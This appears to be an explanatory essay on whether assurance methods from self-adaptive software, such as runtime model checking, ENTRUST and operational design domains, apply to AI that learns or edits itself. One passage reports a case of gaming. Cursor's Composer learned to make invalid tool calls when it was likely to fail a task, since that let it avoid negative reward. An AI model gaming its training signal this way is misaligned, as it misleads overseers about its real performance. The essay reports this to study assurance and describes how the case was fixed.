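# Whether the assurance of self-adaptive software carries over to self-modifying and continually learning AI

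## Self-adaptive software, learning AI and the question of transfer

Self-adaptive software monitors itself and its surroundings while it runs, and changes its own configuration to keep meeting set goals. For example, a web service might start extra servers when traffic rises. Engineers have worked on such systems for about two decades and have developed methods for showing that a program still meets its requirements as it reconfigures itself. Some AI systems now change after release too. They accumulate memories and skills, update their weights (the numbers that determine what the model does), or rewrite parts of their own code. Whether the older methods work for these systems depends on what those methods assume.

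### How self-adaptive software works

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) defines a self-adaptive system by two principles. Seen from outside, the system reaches its goals under changing and uncertain conditions with little or no human help. Seen from inside, it has two distinct parts, a managed system that does the work for users and a managing system that monitors and reconfigures the managed system.

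The example is a simplified version of DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network. Battery-powered nodes called motes measure things like temperature or the presence of people, and pass their readings from mote to mote to a central gateway. Radio interference varies with the weather. The network has to keep packet loss (the share of messages that never arrive) below a threshold while making the batteries last as long as possible. These goals conflict because a stronger signal loses fewer messages but drains the battery faster. The managing system runs on the gateway and can set the radios to minimum, medium or maximum power. Each of these three settings is an adaptation option, and together they form the adaptation space.

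Suppose the network must deliver 5 packets per second and interference is −5 dB (on the paper's scale, more negative means worse). Minimum power is enough, and the batteries last 5 to 8 years. Demand then rises to 20 packets per second. The managing system evaluates the settings and finds that medium and maximum power both meet the demand. It picks medium, which gives 3 to 5 years of battery life, rather than maximum, which gives 1 to 3. When interference worsens to −20 dB, only maximum power meets the demand. Once demand falls and the interference clears, the managing system returns to medium and then to minimum.

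To do this, the managing system runs a loop. It monitors demand, interference and the current setting. It analyses whether the goals still hold and, if they don't, estimates how well each option would meet them. It plans the switch to the best option and executes it by sending the motes the new setting. These four steps draw on shared knowledge, which is why the loop is called MAPE-K. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the design to a 2003 paper by Kephart and Chess. For assurance, the most important piece of that knowledge is the runtime model, an explicit description of the system's behaviour that stays up to date during operation. The managing system can use it to predict packet loss at medium power before any radio changes its setting.

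This is easy mostly because people chose the three settings, wrote the model, and fixed the range of conditions the network has to handle (its operational design domain).

### Assurance and uncertainty

Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, define assurance for such systems as "providing evidence for requirements compliance". Some of the evidence can be collected offline and some while the system operates. Weyns and colleagues argue that evidence collected once, before launch, isn't enough, because much of what matters is still uncertain at that point. They set ten requirements for what they call perpetual assurance, a process in which people and the system together keep producing new evidence over the system's whole lifetime.

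They review seven families of methods: formal proof, simulation, runtime verification, sanity checks, contracts, model checking and testing. They group these by how much of the work people do and how much the system does. For AI, it matters more whether a method needs a model of the system. Formal proof, simulation and model checking compute over such a model, so someone must first write one. Testing, sanity checks, contracts and most runtime verification check what the actual program does, and can work without any account of why it does it.

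Uncertainty can sit in different places, and the place makes a large difference to which methods survive. A small example shows how. Take a reading that travels over two radio links with loss probabilities p₁ and p₂. If the links fail independently, the chance of losing the reading is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If the formula is right but p₁ and p₂ are unknown, the uncertainty is in the parameters. The gateway can count lost packets, estimate both values at, say, 0.1, and calculate a loss of 19%. If a mote then starts routing through a third link that also loses a tenth of its packets, the real loss is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This uncertainty is structural, because the formula omits the third link, and better estimates of p₁ and p₂ cannot close the gap.

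One technique that Weyns and colleagues review relies on this difference. Engineers derive a formula like the one above for a whole system at design time, and the running system only has to insert measured values, which takes little computation. The technique suits systems with a static architecture or a limited number of configurations. When the architecture changes, the formula may no longer apply, and the computationally demanding derivation has to be repeated.

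The catalogue also lists "automatic learning" as a source of uncertainty, and places it in the parameters or the structure depending on the generality of the concepts the software may learn. Another listed source is model drift, which occurs when adaptation changes the system's structure and the model no longer matches it. This is classed as structural uncertainty. The field was therefore considering learning software well before self-editing chatbots became a concern.

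### How AI systems change after release

According to published accounts, the leading AI models of late 2026 do not change their weights in response to their users. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an October survey that draws on 683 papers, reports that the parameters of deployed large language models (the models behind chatbots) "typically remain fixed". *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a November preprint, starts from the same premise, that a model is "trained once and frozen". When Anthropic's assistant Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting notes in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January. These sources describe general practice and do not audit what each company runs. The survey's "typically" also allows for exceptions.

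Model weights are frozen for two reasons. First, training a model on something new tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The second reason bears more directly on assurance. "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust," Gabe Goodhart of IBM said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. A model that worked yesterday should work today, and a model that keeps learning might behave differently for different users.

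Developers routinely retrain a model and ship a replacement. Any of the weights may change, and the developer decides when the new version goes out. Engineers usually collect the data and design the training by hand, and The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports that Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik see this dependence on human engineers as a basic limitation of current AI. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has a much faster process, which retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, turns them into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, runs the result against a set of evaluations, and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. The whole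 cycle takes about five hours, and each version stays fixed while it serves users. In an A/B test, the method raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Updating weights during use is rarer and mostly still research. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and attaches a small memory module that changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, according to Transformer. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a newer Google proposal that gives the model a scheduled "sleep" phase. The model stops taking input, moves what it picked up during use into previously dormant parts of its long-term weights, then rehearses on data it generates. People still write the training rules and the architecture stays fixed, and Google has not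 said that any product uses the method. Narrow commercial products have gone further. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports on a continual-learning feature for factory image recognition from the firm MVTec.

In the preprint by Fan and colleagues, the model itself makes the change. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and a programming session with all training tools switched off. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions reported for the protocol behind that result. A related preprint, *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), lets the edited model write the next edit, but merges an edit only if it helps on a set of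 problems the editor never sees. It finds that an improved model rarely improves itself again. These are early results, and the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication of the Fan result by 26 November. It also notes that Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every self-made model.

Memory and skills are where change after release is already ordinary. An AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) can store a user's preferences, save a procedure that worked, or add a tool, while its weights stay exactly as they were. Chen and colleagues write the agent at step t as

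Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ),

where Θ stands for the weights and other model-side state, M for memory and context, T for tools and skills, and W for workflows. Any of the four can change later behaviour. The agent's own loop often does the choosing: it proposes updates from what just happened, selects one by some measure of usefulness, and commits it, with or without a separate check on authorisation. The survey stresses that a harmless memory can become unsafe later, when the agent reuses it with more authority or in a wider setting than the one it came from. On the other hand this kind of change is easy to see. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) points out that when an agent changes explicit text and leaves its parameters alone, each update stays inspectable and reversible.

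Finally, some agents rewrite their own code, usually the harness, which is the program around the model that feeds it context, gives it tools and controls what happens next. *Exo* (2026) describes an architecture in which agents can revise every aspect of their harness in the middle of a task. An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, keeps a collection of coding agents that have modified themselves and scores each one on a benchmark. Both examples come from the research literature and don't show that the practice is common in products.

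### Where the comparison strains

The DeltaIoT designers listed three options and supplied a model that predicts what each will do. A system that learns or modifies itself generally has neither such a list nor such a model. In the Fan experiment, the model could in principle set its billions of weights to any values. No formula can predict from a proposed edit how accurate the edited model will be, let alone how safe. The only way to find out is to make the edit and run the result. Fan and colleagues had the model do this, answering the same problems with the same random seeds with and without the edit. They gave the same task and tools to a smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion weights, and it submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

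Cursor's experience shows the same gap in a deployed product. At one stage the training process discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because this spared it the negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. Nobody had listed deliberate invalid calls as an option, and no model of Composer predicted them. In the vocabulary of Weyns and colleagues, this is a severe form of structural uncertainty, because there was no model whose structure could be corrected.

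The split between managed and managing system also becomes less clear. Cursor keeps it, since the model does the work and the company's pipeline monitors, analyses, plans and executes. The one difference is that the pipeline tests a candidate after building it, while the sensor network predicts the effect beforehand. When a model edits its own weights, the same weights do the users' work and design the change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) states that, as a result, self-evolving agents don't meet an assumption behind most guarantees in machine learning, which is that the data, the evaluator and the set of possible models come from outside the thing being updated.

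The two kinds of system overlap, because plenty of self-adaptive software learns. Weyns and Andersson acknowledge that when a system contains a neural network, it may not be feasible to guarantee the network's predictions outside its training data. Li and colleagues survey proposals to use language models as the analyser or planner inside the MAPE-K loop. In some proposals, successful experiences are summarised and reused as skills, which is the same kind of change that Chen and colleagues study in agents. Research on learning AI also draws on work on self-adaptive software. For example, *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, cites Kephart and Chess and the runtime verification literature as background.

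Some AI updates are tightly bounded. Sengupta's own architecture freezes the base model and allows changes only to a small steering adapter and a versioned harness, each subject to a statistical test before it takes effect. He acknowledges that such tests can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces. Even the self-editing experiment blocks edits to the input embedding and the output layer, and it provides a ready-made operation, W − αuuᵀW, which weakens by a fraction α whatever the weight matrix W writes along one direction u. If an engineer fixed u in advance and allowed three values of α, the adaptation space would have three members, much like the radios. There would still be no model to predict which member is best, but the engineer could test all three.

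So for any particular system, it matters how large and how well described the set of possible changes is, and whether anyone can predict the effect of a change without trying it. An agent that appends readable notes to a file does better on the first point than a model that rewrites its weights, but the effects of a change are hard to predict in both.

### Three answers

One possible answer is that the methods carry over once engineers extend them. Weyns and Andersson come closest to this view, but that is an inference, since they do not discuss self-modifying AI. They argue that a system with an explicit description of the conditions it must cover can detect when it leaves them, evolve to cover new ones, and check the result against the new description. They count learning algorithms among the parts such a system could add while running, and hold that any software has a range of conditions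 it can handle, whether or not anyone has written it down. They also call their architecture exploratory and in parts speculative. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) also suggests this answer, since it describes ENTRUST, which combines verification before and during operation, as a method for "self-adaptive and learning-enabled systems". *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) is more cautious about AI agents. It treats runtime assurance as necessary, but finds that most papers on monitoring offer local safeguards with no connection to requirements or to evidence an auditor could use.

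A narrower answer is that only black-box methods carry over, meaning those that judge or restrict an AI's inputs and outputs without requiring an account of its inner workings. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby come closest to this view, again by inference, because they write about AI in general and not AI that changes itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that people consider this infeasible for AI and machine learning, so confidence has to come from somewhere other than the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" and not for "safe AI". If that is right for a frozen network, it should apply even more strongly to one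 that changes every week. But Bloomfield and Rushby also write that testing alone is insufficient when the required confidence is very high, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on black-box evidence.

The pessimistic answer is that open-ended change defeats the methods. This too has to be inferred, since no author named so far argues it outright. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can predictably control the creativity of systems built to keep innovating. They leave the question open, but it leads to the argument that such a system is valuable because it produces what its designers did not foresee, so no list of options, model or test suite drawn up in advance will cover it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) says that the risks of open-ended AI differ from those of AI with bounded tasks,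 but it recommends oversight and continuous safety evaluation, which would make little sense if assurance were hopeless.

An October 2026 column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, defends the pessimistic answer for pre-release evaluation only. It argues that once models adjust their weights on the fly, a pre-release test shows only the abilities a model had on the day of the test, and the model may soon be very different. The column gives the example of a law firm whose model absorbs every opinion and correction the firm produces, and becomes very good at spotting loopholes that criminals could exploit. No pre-release test would catch that ability because it would not exist yet. Regulators who use model size or training compute as a stand-in for capability would miss it too, since a small model could learn abilities far beyond what its size suggests. The columnist adds that continued weight changes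 seem to make models forget their safety guardrails. The column proposes that the law require developers to build guardrails that survive continual learning, and beyond that point hold whoever deploys the model strictly liable for the harm it does.

The column overreaches in one place, when it says that safety concerns are probably all that keeps the laboratories from shipping such models. Catastrophic forgetting is also a technical obstacle, and the research on Titans and the sleep phase exists largely to get around it. The column's central point about pre-release testing seems right, and Weyns and colleagues started from the same point in 2019, when they argued that evidence has to be gathered for as long as the system runs. Unlike the law firm, they could assume that someone knows which evidence to collect.

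## Verifying every option against a model before switching

The designers of a sensor network or a web service can often write the requirement as a formula and the system's behaviour as a model. Before switching to a new configuration, the managing system can then calculate whether that configuration would meet the requirement. Engineers call this runtime model checking. It gives stronger evidence about the model than testing does, because it covers every behaviour the model allows, not just the cases someone tried. It also requires more preparation, much of which is hard to do for an AI system.

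### How the check works

The model is usually a Markov chain, which is a set of states with the probabilities of moving between them. A call to an online service, for instance, moves from "called" to either "answered" or "failed". Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, such as "the probability of eventually reaching 'answered' is at least 0.99". A program called a model checker, such as PRISM, computes the probability from the chain and the formula.

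When something changes, the managing system re-estimates the probabilities in the model from observations of the running system. It then checks each adaptation option against the requirement, discards those that fail, and picks the best of the rest, often the one that uses the fewest resources.

Suppose an application can get an answer from service A, which succeeds with probability 0.97 and costs 1 cent a call, or from service B, which succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs 2 cents a call. Each request must succeed with probability at least 0.99. Neither service meets this requirement alone, so the application may make a second call when the first one fails. A's provider accepts only one call per request, which leaves five options: A alone, B alone, A then B, B then A, or B twice.

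| Option | Success, A at 0.97 | Average price | Success, A at 0.70 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| B only | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| A then B | 0.9985 | 1.06 | 0.985 | 1.60 |
| B then A | 0.9985 | 2.05 | 0.985 | 2.05 |
| B then B | 0.9975 | 2.10 | 0.9975 | 2.10 |

At first three options pass, and the managing system picks the cheapest, "A then B", which tries B only if A fails. Its success probability is 1 − 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.9985. If A's success rate falls to 0.70, that probability drops to 1 − 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.985, and the option no longer passes. Only "B then B" still passes, at 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, so the managing system switches to it even though it costs more.

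The managing system has to find out that A has got worse. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, set out the standard Bayesian formula for this. If the old estimate was p₀, with the weight of n₀ observations behind it, and k of the last n calls succeeded, the new estimate is

p = n₀/(n₀ + n) · p₀ + n/(n₀ + n) · k/n.

Say the old estimate for A is 0.97 with a weight n₀ of 100 observations, and A now succeeds 70% of the time. After 100 more calls, the estimate is 0.835. This gives A then B an estimated success probability of 0.992, so it passes the check although it should fail. It fails the check only once the estimate for A drops below 0.80, which takes more than 170 calls. Gerasimou and Zhao warn that such outdated values lead to wrong adaptation decisions. A smaller n₀ makes the system react faster, but also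 makes it more likely to react to noise.

Better data can fix this, but not the example's other weakness. Every two-call figure in the table multiplies failure probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose B fails because of outages that last several minutes. A second call straight after a failed one then fails too, so B then B succeeds 95% of the time instead of 99.75%. If the managing system estimates B's reliability from first calls only, the estimate stays at 0.95 however long the system runs. If it counts both calls, the estimate settles near 0.905, from which the model predicts 0.991, and the option still passes. This is structural uncertainty, as with the third radio link that the packet-loss formula left out, and re-estimating the parameters doesn't test for it.

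The counts would expose the dependence if the model gave the second call its own probability, but an engineer would have to suspect the dependence first. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe a similar problem in larger systems. Engineers would like to check the parts separately and combine the results, but properties that hold for each part typically don't hold for the whole, because the parts depend on one another. Weyns and Iftikhar (2019), in *ActivFORMS*, a method that runs such checks in a working sensor network, concede that the choice of option is "only as good as the runtime models" and want engineers to back the formal results with testing or simulation. In the example, comparing the predicted 99.75% with the share of requests that succeed would quickly reveal the mistake.

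### ENTRUST on two systems

ENTRUST is one of the more complete applications of this method. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) evaluates it on an underwater vehicle and a currency trading system.

The vehicle gathers ocean data with three sensors. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. Among the configurations that meet both requirements, it should use the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy use and travel time. It can choose from seven combinations of active sensors and 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second, which gives 147 options. In one scenario, the vehicle was using sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 metres per second when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. With those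 settings, it would then have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller checked all 147 options and switched to sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.

The trading system has six services, each with two interchangeable implementations, giving 2⁶ = 64 options. Its workflow must succeed with probability at least 0.9 and respond within 5 seconds. Checking every option on a laptop took under 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and under 2 seconds for the trading system. Both systems allow 2 seconds to find a suitable option. If they find none, the vehicle stops and the trading system skips the order.

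Calinescu and colleagues also checked the controller itself before deployment, for example to show that it can never get stuck and that it always stops the vehicle when the 2 seconds run out. They repeated the vehicle experiment with three to six sensors and random energy costs. Because ENTRUST checks every option, it found a suitable configuration whenever one existed. The vehicle and its failures were simulated and the trading system was a prototype, so the results are evidence that the method works, but they don't show how it performs in the field. The team also assumed that the managed system and its requirements were correct to begin with. The checking time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or services, which they estimate limits this version to hundreds of options.

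### When there are too many options to check

Engineers have two main ways around that limit. The first is to check each option less exhaustively. Statistical model checking runs a model many times as a simulation and estimates the probability from the results, within a margin ±ε and at a chosen confidence level 1 − α. Weyns and Iftikhar describe theirs as the first approach to use it at runtime to analyse the options. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a sufficient number of independent runs:

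N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 runs, whatever the number of states in the model. In the two-service example, that margin isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.985 from the required 0.99. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, so the method suits requirements that options clearly meet or miss.

The second way is to check fewer options and let machine learning choose which. In *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (2022), Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues tested this only in simulation, on two versions of the DeltaIoT sensor network, one with 15 motes and 216 options and the other with 37 motes and 4,096. A neural network predicts which options are likely to meet the goals, and the model checker examines only those. Its results become training data, so the neural network keeps learning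 while the system runs. The researchers report a negligible effect on how well the system meets its goals, compared with checking every option, but say the findings need further validation before anyone generalises them. *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023) covers a range of related methods and notes that several make predictions at the level of coarse system features, not individual options.

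Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making*, worked out what this shortcut costs. They used linear regression to shortlist configurations with low predicted packet loss, then applied statistical model checking to the shortlist. Without the shortlist, the result carries confidence 1 − α. With it, the guaranteed confidence drops to

(1 − η)(1 − α)²(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ),

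where η is the chance that the bound on the regression's error is wrong, n is the number of near-best options, and p is the estimated chance that any one of them makes the shortlist. They set α to 0.1, so the squared term alone lowers the confidence from 90% to 81%. The guaranteed margin of error widens as well. Over a run of 200 adaptation cycles, with the first 30 used for training, the packet loss of the chosen option was on average 2.1 percentage points away from that of the best of all 4,096, and in the worst case 10.4 points away.

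These losses mostly affect quality. The learner can discard a good option, but the model checker still examines every option the learner proposes and rejects the bad ones. An unreliable learning component can therefore be useful, as long as something reliable checks its suggestions. The bound is less well founded, because it assumes that all the training examples come from one fixed distribution, which is no longer true if the system whose behaviour the learner predicts is changing.

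### Four conditions, and how AI systems fare

The method needs a set of options that someone can list, a model that accurately predicts their effects, a formal requirement, and enough time to finish before the answer goes out of date. Weyns and Iftikhar are unusually explicit about most of these conditions. They assume a limited number of configurations, engineers who know enough to build the models, known probability distributions for the uncertainties, and an environment that changes much more slowly than the system adapts. They consider only uncertainty in parameters. They also exclude systems containing "entities that pursue their own goals", because these raise questions of trust that the method doesn't address. Some AI agents would seem to fall under this exclusion, though Weyns and Iftikhar were not writing about them.

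Listing every possible weight update seems infeasible. Even if each of the 27 billion weights in the self-editing experiment by Fan and colleagues could only stay where it is or move one step up or down, there would be 3 to the power of 27 billion possible updates, a number with nearly 13 billion digits. Listing every version of a code file seems no more feasible, since a one-kilobyte file can have 2⁸¹⁹² different contents. A verifier doesn't need such a list if it can check the one change that the AI proposes, but this approach lacks ENTRUST's ability to find a suitable configuration whenever one exists.

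The lack of a faithful model is more serious. In one respect a neural network is easier to describe than a radio link, because its weights specify exactly what it will compute. For small networks, this is enough to prove some properties. Gheibi and colleagues cite Reluplex, a tool that its developers applied to collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, where the network takes a few physical quantities as input. A chatbot's input is whatever people write, and the effect of its answers depends on what people do with them, but no one has a Markov chain that models this behavior.

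Estimating probabilities from experience doesn't solve this either, because the old counts may no longer hold after an update. In the two-service example, the managing system needed more than 170 calls to detect that A had changed. It would need new observations after every update, and many more than 170 to estimate how often rare failures occur. Code rewrites are somewhat easier to model, since code has an exact meaning that tools can analyse. But an AI agent's harness consists largely of calls to a language model, so any model of the harness has to include assumptions about the language model's replies.

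Some requirements for AI are easy to formalise, such as "the agent never deletes a file outside its working directory". "The agent doesn't mislead its user" is harder to formalise, because a model checker needs each state labelled as misleading or not, and labelling them takes the judgement that the formula was supposed to replace. Cheng and colleagues saw this difficulty in ordinary software, describing trust as hard to quantify but one of the most important things to certify. A verifier for AI changes would therefore mostly cover narrow requirements about actions and leave out broader ones about intentions or honesty.

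AI systems meet the time requirement for this kind of verification better than the other conditions, at least when people control the release. Cursor's retraining cycle takes about five hours, while ENTRUST gets 2 seconds. An agent that revises its own harness in the middle of a task leaves much less time than a retraining cycle does. Even with enough time, verification is impossible without a model to check.

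### What Rice's theorem rules out

There is also a mathematical limit, which people sometimes take to settle the matter. Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

No verifier can always tell whether a program will ever print a certain password. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that silently runs P on x and prints the password if and only if that run finishes. A verifier that could always tell whether such programs print the password could therefore decide whether any program finishes on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property of behaviour, such as whether a program is safe.

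For an AI that rewrites its own code freely, this means that no verifier can accept every safe rewrite, reject every unsafe one, and always reach a decision. A verifier can still keep out unsafe changes by rejecting any it can't decide, though it will then refuse some safe ones. It can also do all three for a restricted class of changes. All the options in the two-service example are finite Markov chains, so a model checker can decide whether each one is safe.

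Rice's theorem also has limited bearing on weight updates. A fixed network that processes an input of limited length performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so whether it ever produces a given output is decidable in principle, although known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Undecidability returns when the network controls an agent that can run programs and store unlimited notes. But real computers have finite memory, so the practical obstacle is still the enormous number of states. Rice's theorem therefore only weakly supports the view that open-ended change defeats assurance. The lack of a faithful model and a formal requirement is a much better argument for that view.

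### Making the AI write changes that a verifier can check

If a verifier can only handle restricted changes, the AI could be made to express its changes in a restricted form. This seems to be the best case for carrying the method over, and we can now judge it by an experiment. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write the controllers of a self-adaptive system and used PRISM to check every controller before it could act.

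Their main test is a grid world, a simplified map on which an agent must visit three goals in order while avoiding static obstacles and one that moves. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The agent must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, visit them in the right order with probability at least 0.8, and avoid the moving obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7. Each new map is a new problem, for which the system must have a verified controller before it starts.

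The language model can only write a rule list, an ordered series of conditions and actions built from a fixed vocabulary. One rule, for example, allows any move that brings the agent closer to the next goal, doesn't hit a wall, and can't slip into the moving obstacle's path. The only numbers allowed in the rules are 0 and 1, which stops the language model from memorising particular maps. PRISM then computes the worst-case probability for each requirement, over all the choices that the rules leave open. If a requirement fails, the language model receives a report on where the problem occurred and which rule allowed it, and tries again.

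Before each run, the adaptation manager tests whether its current rule list passes on the new map. If it doesn't, the manager tries the others in its library and requests a new one only if none of them passes. If that fails too, the manager can postpone the run. In one example, the current list reaches the second goal before the third with probability 0.793, just under the required 0.8, and the newly written list raises this to 0.822.

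Rule lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model, passed on 91% of the unseen random maps and 89% of the unseen maps from three families with a regular layout. The best alternative, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, reached 77% and 60%. Rule lists written by two other language models passed on 68% to 94%, also ahead of the alternatives. The language models were shown maps of at most 11 by 11 cells, but many of the test maps were larger, up to 20 by 20. On a second benchmark, based on software that shares a Mars rover's resources between users, every rule list passed.

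When Arya and colleagues used the first rule list that Haiku wrote, without feedback or repair, it passed the check on only half of the random maps it was written for, and on 37% of those in the layout families. A system that trusted the language model without checking would have run controllers that break the requirements. With PRISM in the loop, the bad rule lists took up time but never reached the agent.

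Checking a stored rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and generating a new one took 808 seconds. Computing a controller from scratch that meets all the requirements on a single grid map took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list, but less time than generating a new one. Using the language model therefore saves time only if its lists are reused. Reusing a list makes up for the time spent generating it after about nine maps of 10 by 10 cells, or three maps of 14 by 14 cells.

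In the third benchmark, a version of Pac-Man, the probability of being caught had to stay at or below 0.56. No method produced a controller that passed for games longer than 20 steps, and the test games lasted 50 and 100. This was partly because the threshold was very strict, only 0.009 above the best achievable value at 50 steps. In a separate series of 36 shorter games, the manager postponed 13 because no stored list passed, and all 13 attempts to generate a new one failed. On the grid maps it also postponed a few runs for which a suitable controller did exist. Because the manager can answer "don't know", the system stays within its requirements but sometimes does nothing.

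The guarantees hold only relative to the models, which Arya and colleagues assume are exact. If the robot's wheels slip more than 30% of the time, or if one slip makes the next more likely, the proof does not apply to the real robot. They also wrote the vocabulary by hand for each benchmark, including terms such as "closer" and "risky" that contain much of the knowledge about the task. All three domains are benchmarks whose published models may have been in the language models' training data. Arya and colleagues next want to have the language model write the vocabulary, and to check stored rule lists against models that the system updates from runtime data.

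The experiment removes one of the obstacles for self-modifying AI. There are far too many possible rule lists to enumerate, but the manager can verify whichever one the language model proposes, usually within seconds. The language model can be opaque, since only verified rules take effect. But people still supplied the environment model and the requirements, and restricting how an AI writes its changes can't provide those. The language model's weights also stayed fixed, so the result applies to an AI that adds skills to a library, not to one that retrains itself.

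It is uncertain how much of a general-purpose agent could be verified this way. Its rules for retrying failed calls, choosing between services or granting permissions could be written in a restricted language, and a verifier could check them much as it checks the two services. A saved note on how to handle an angry customer could not be checked like this, because nobody has a formal description of a well-handled complaint. Weight updates are not written in a readable language that could be restricted. The nearest equivalent is a certified update region, a range of weight values proved safe in advance. For changes that fit neither approach, engineers have to build the changed system and gather statistical evidence by testing it.

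## Changes the designers did not anticipate

Runtime model checking handles changes that someone has described in advance, even if a language model chooses among them. But a system that runs for years will eventually face demands or surroundings that none of its options covers, and developers usually respond by writing a new version. Weyns and Andersson call this evolution, as distinct from adaptation, and argue that systems are becoming too complex for people to keep doing it by hand. Their proposal for software that evolves itself starts from a precise statement of what a system can already handle.

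### The operational design domain as a set of points

Weyns and Andersson describe a system's operation with working points, pairs (u, c) in which c is the context and u is the utility the system delivers in that context. The operational design domain of a system S is the set

ODD(S) = {(u, c) : (u, c) satisfies R, B and C},

where R stands for the requirements, B for the constraints and C for the contexts the designers planned for. Engineers of automated vehicles use the same term for the roads, speeds and surroundings a car can handle. They want the car to detect when it leaves these conditions and to reach a safe state.

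In the sensor network, u is throughput and c is interference. The original design delivers up to 30 packets per second when interference is between 0 and −10 dB, and 10 packets per second at −30 dB. Each power setting covers part of this region. For example, delivering 5 packets per second at −28 dB takes maximum power. Adaptation moves the network between parts of the region but never outside it.

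Evolution adds a new region:

ODD(after) = ODD(before) ∪ ODD(e).

Weyns and Andersson call the added region, ODD(e), the evolution target. In their example, stakeholders want up to 40 packets per second at interference levels down to −20 dB, so the target covers 20 to 40 packets per second and 0 to −20 dB. No power setting can meet this target, so the network needs a new mechanism, such as a second radio frequency.

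The union sign means that the system keeps everything it could do before. Weyns and Andersson mention that evolution can also change or remove regions, but they work out only the case where it adds one. This is reasonable for the radio network, since the old radio settings are still there after someone installs a new module. A neural network doesn't keep its old and new abilities separate in this way. Because of catastrophic forgetting, retraining may enlarge the region it covers in one place and shrink it in another, and a test of the new region alone wouldn't show the loss.

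### How a system could extend its own domain

In the architecture that Weyns and Andersson propose, a self-adaptive system tracks its current working point and the boundaries of its domain. A detector looks for anomalies and novelties. If one may push the system outside its domain, the system goes to a safe state. An evolution engine then searches for a new design that meets the evolution target.

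The engine can take new parts from a "computing warehouse", a catalogue of components that software companies would fill. Each component comes with a usage guide explaining how to install it and a data sheet listing what it does and under which conditions. For the network, the engine might find a radio module whose data sheet lists 0 to 50 packets per second at interference from 0 to −30 dB, on either of two frequencies. That range contains the target. The engine checks that the module fits the devices, adds it to a model of the system, and tries configurations in a sandbox until it has enough evidence that the evolved network meets the target. The running system installs the module only after this testing. People can watch on a dashboard, add goals and comment on proposed designs.

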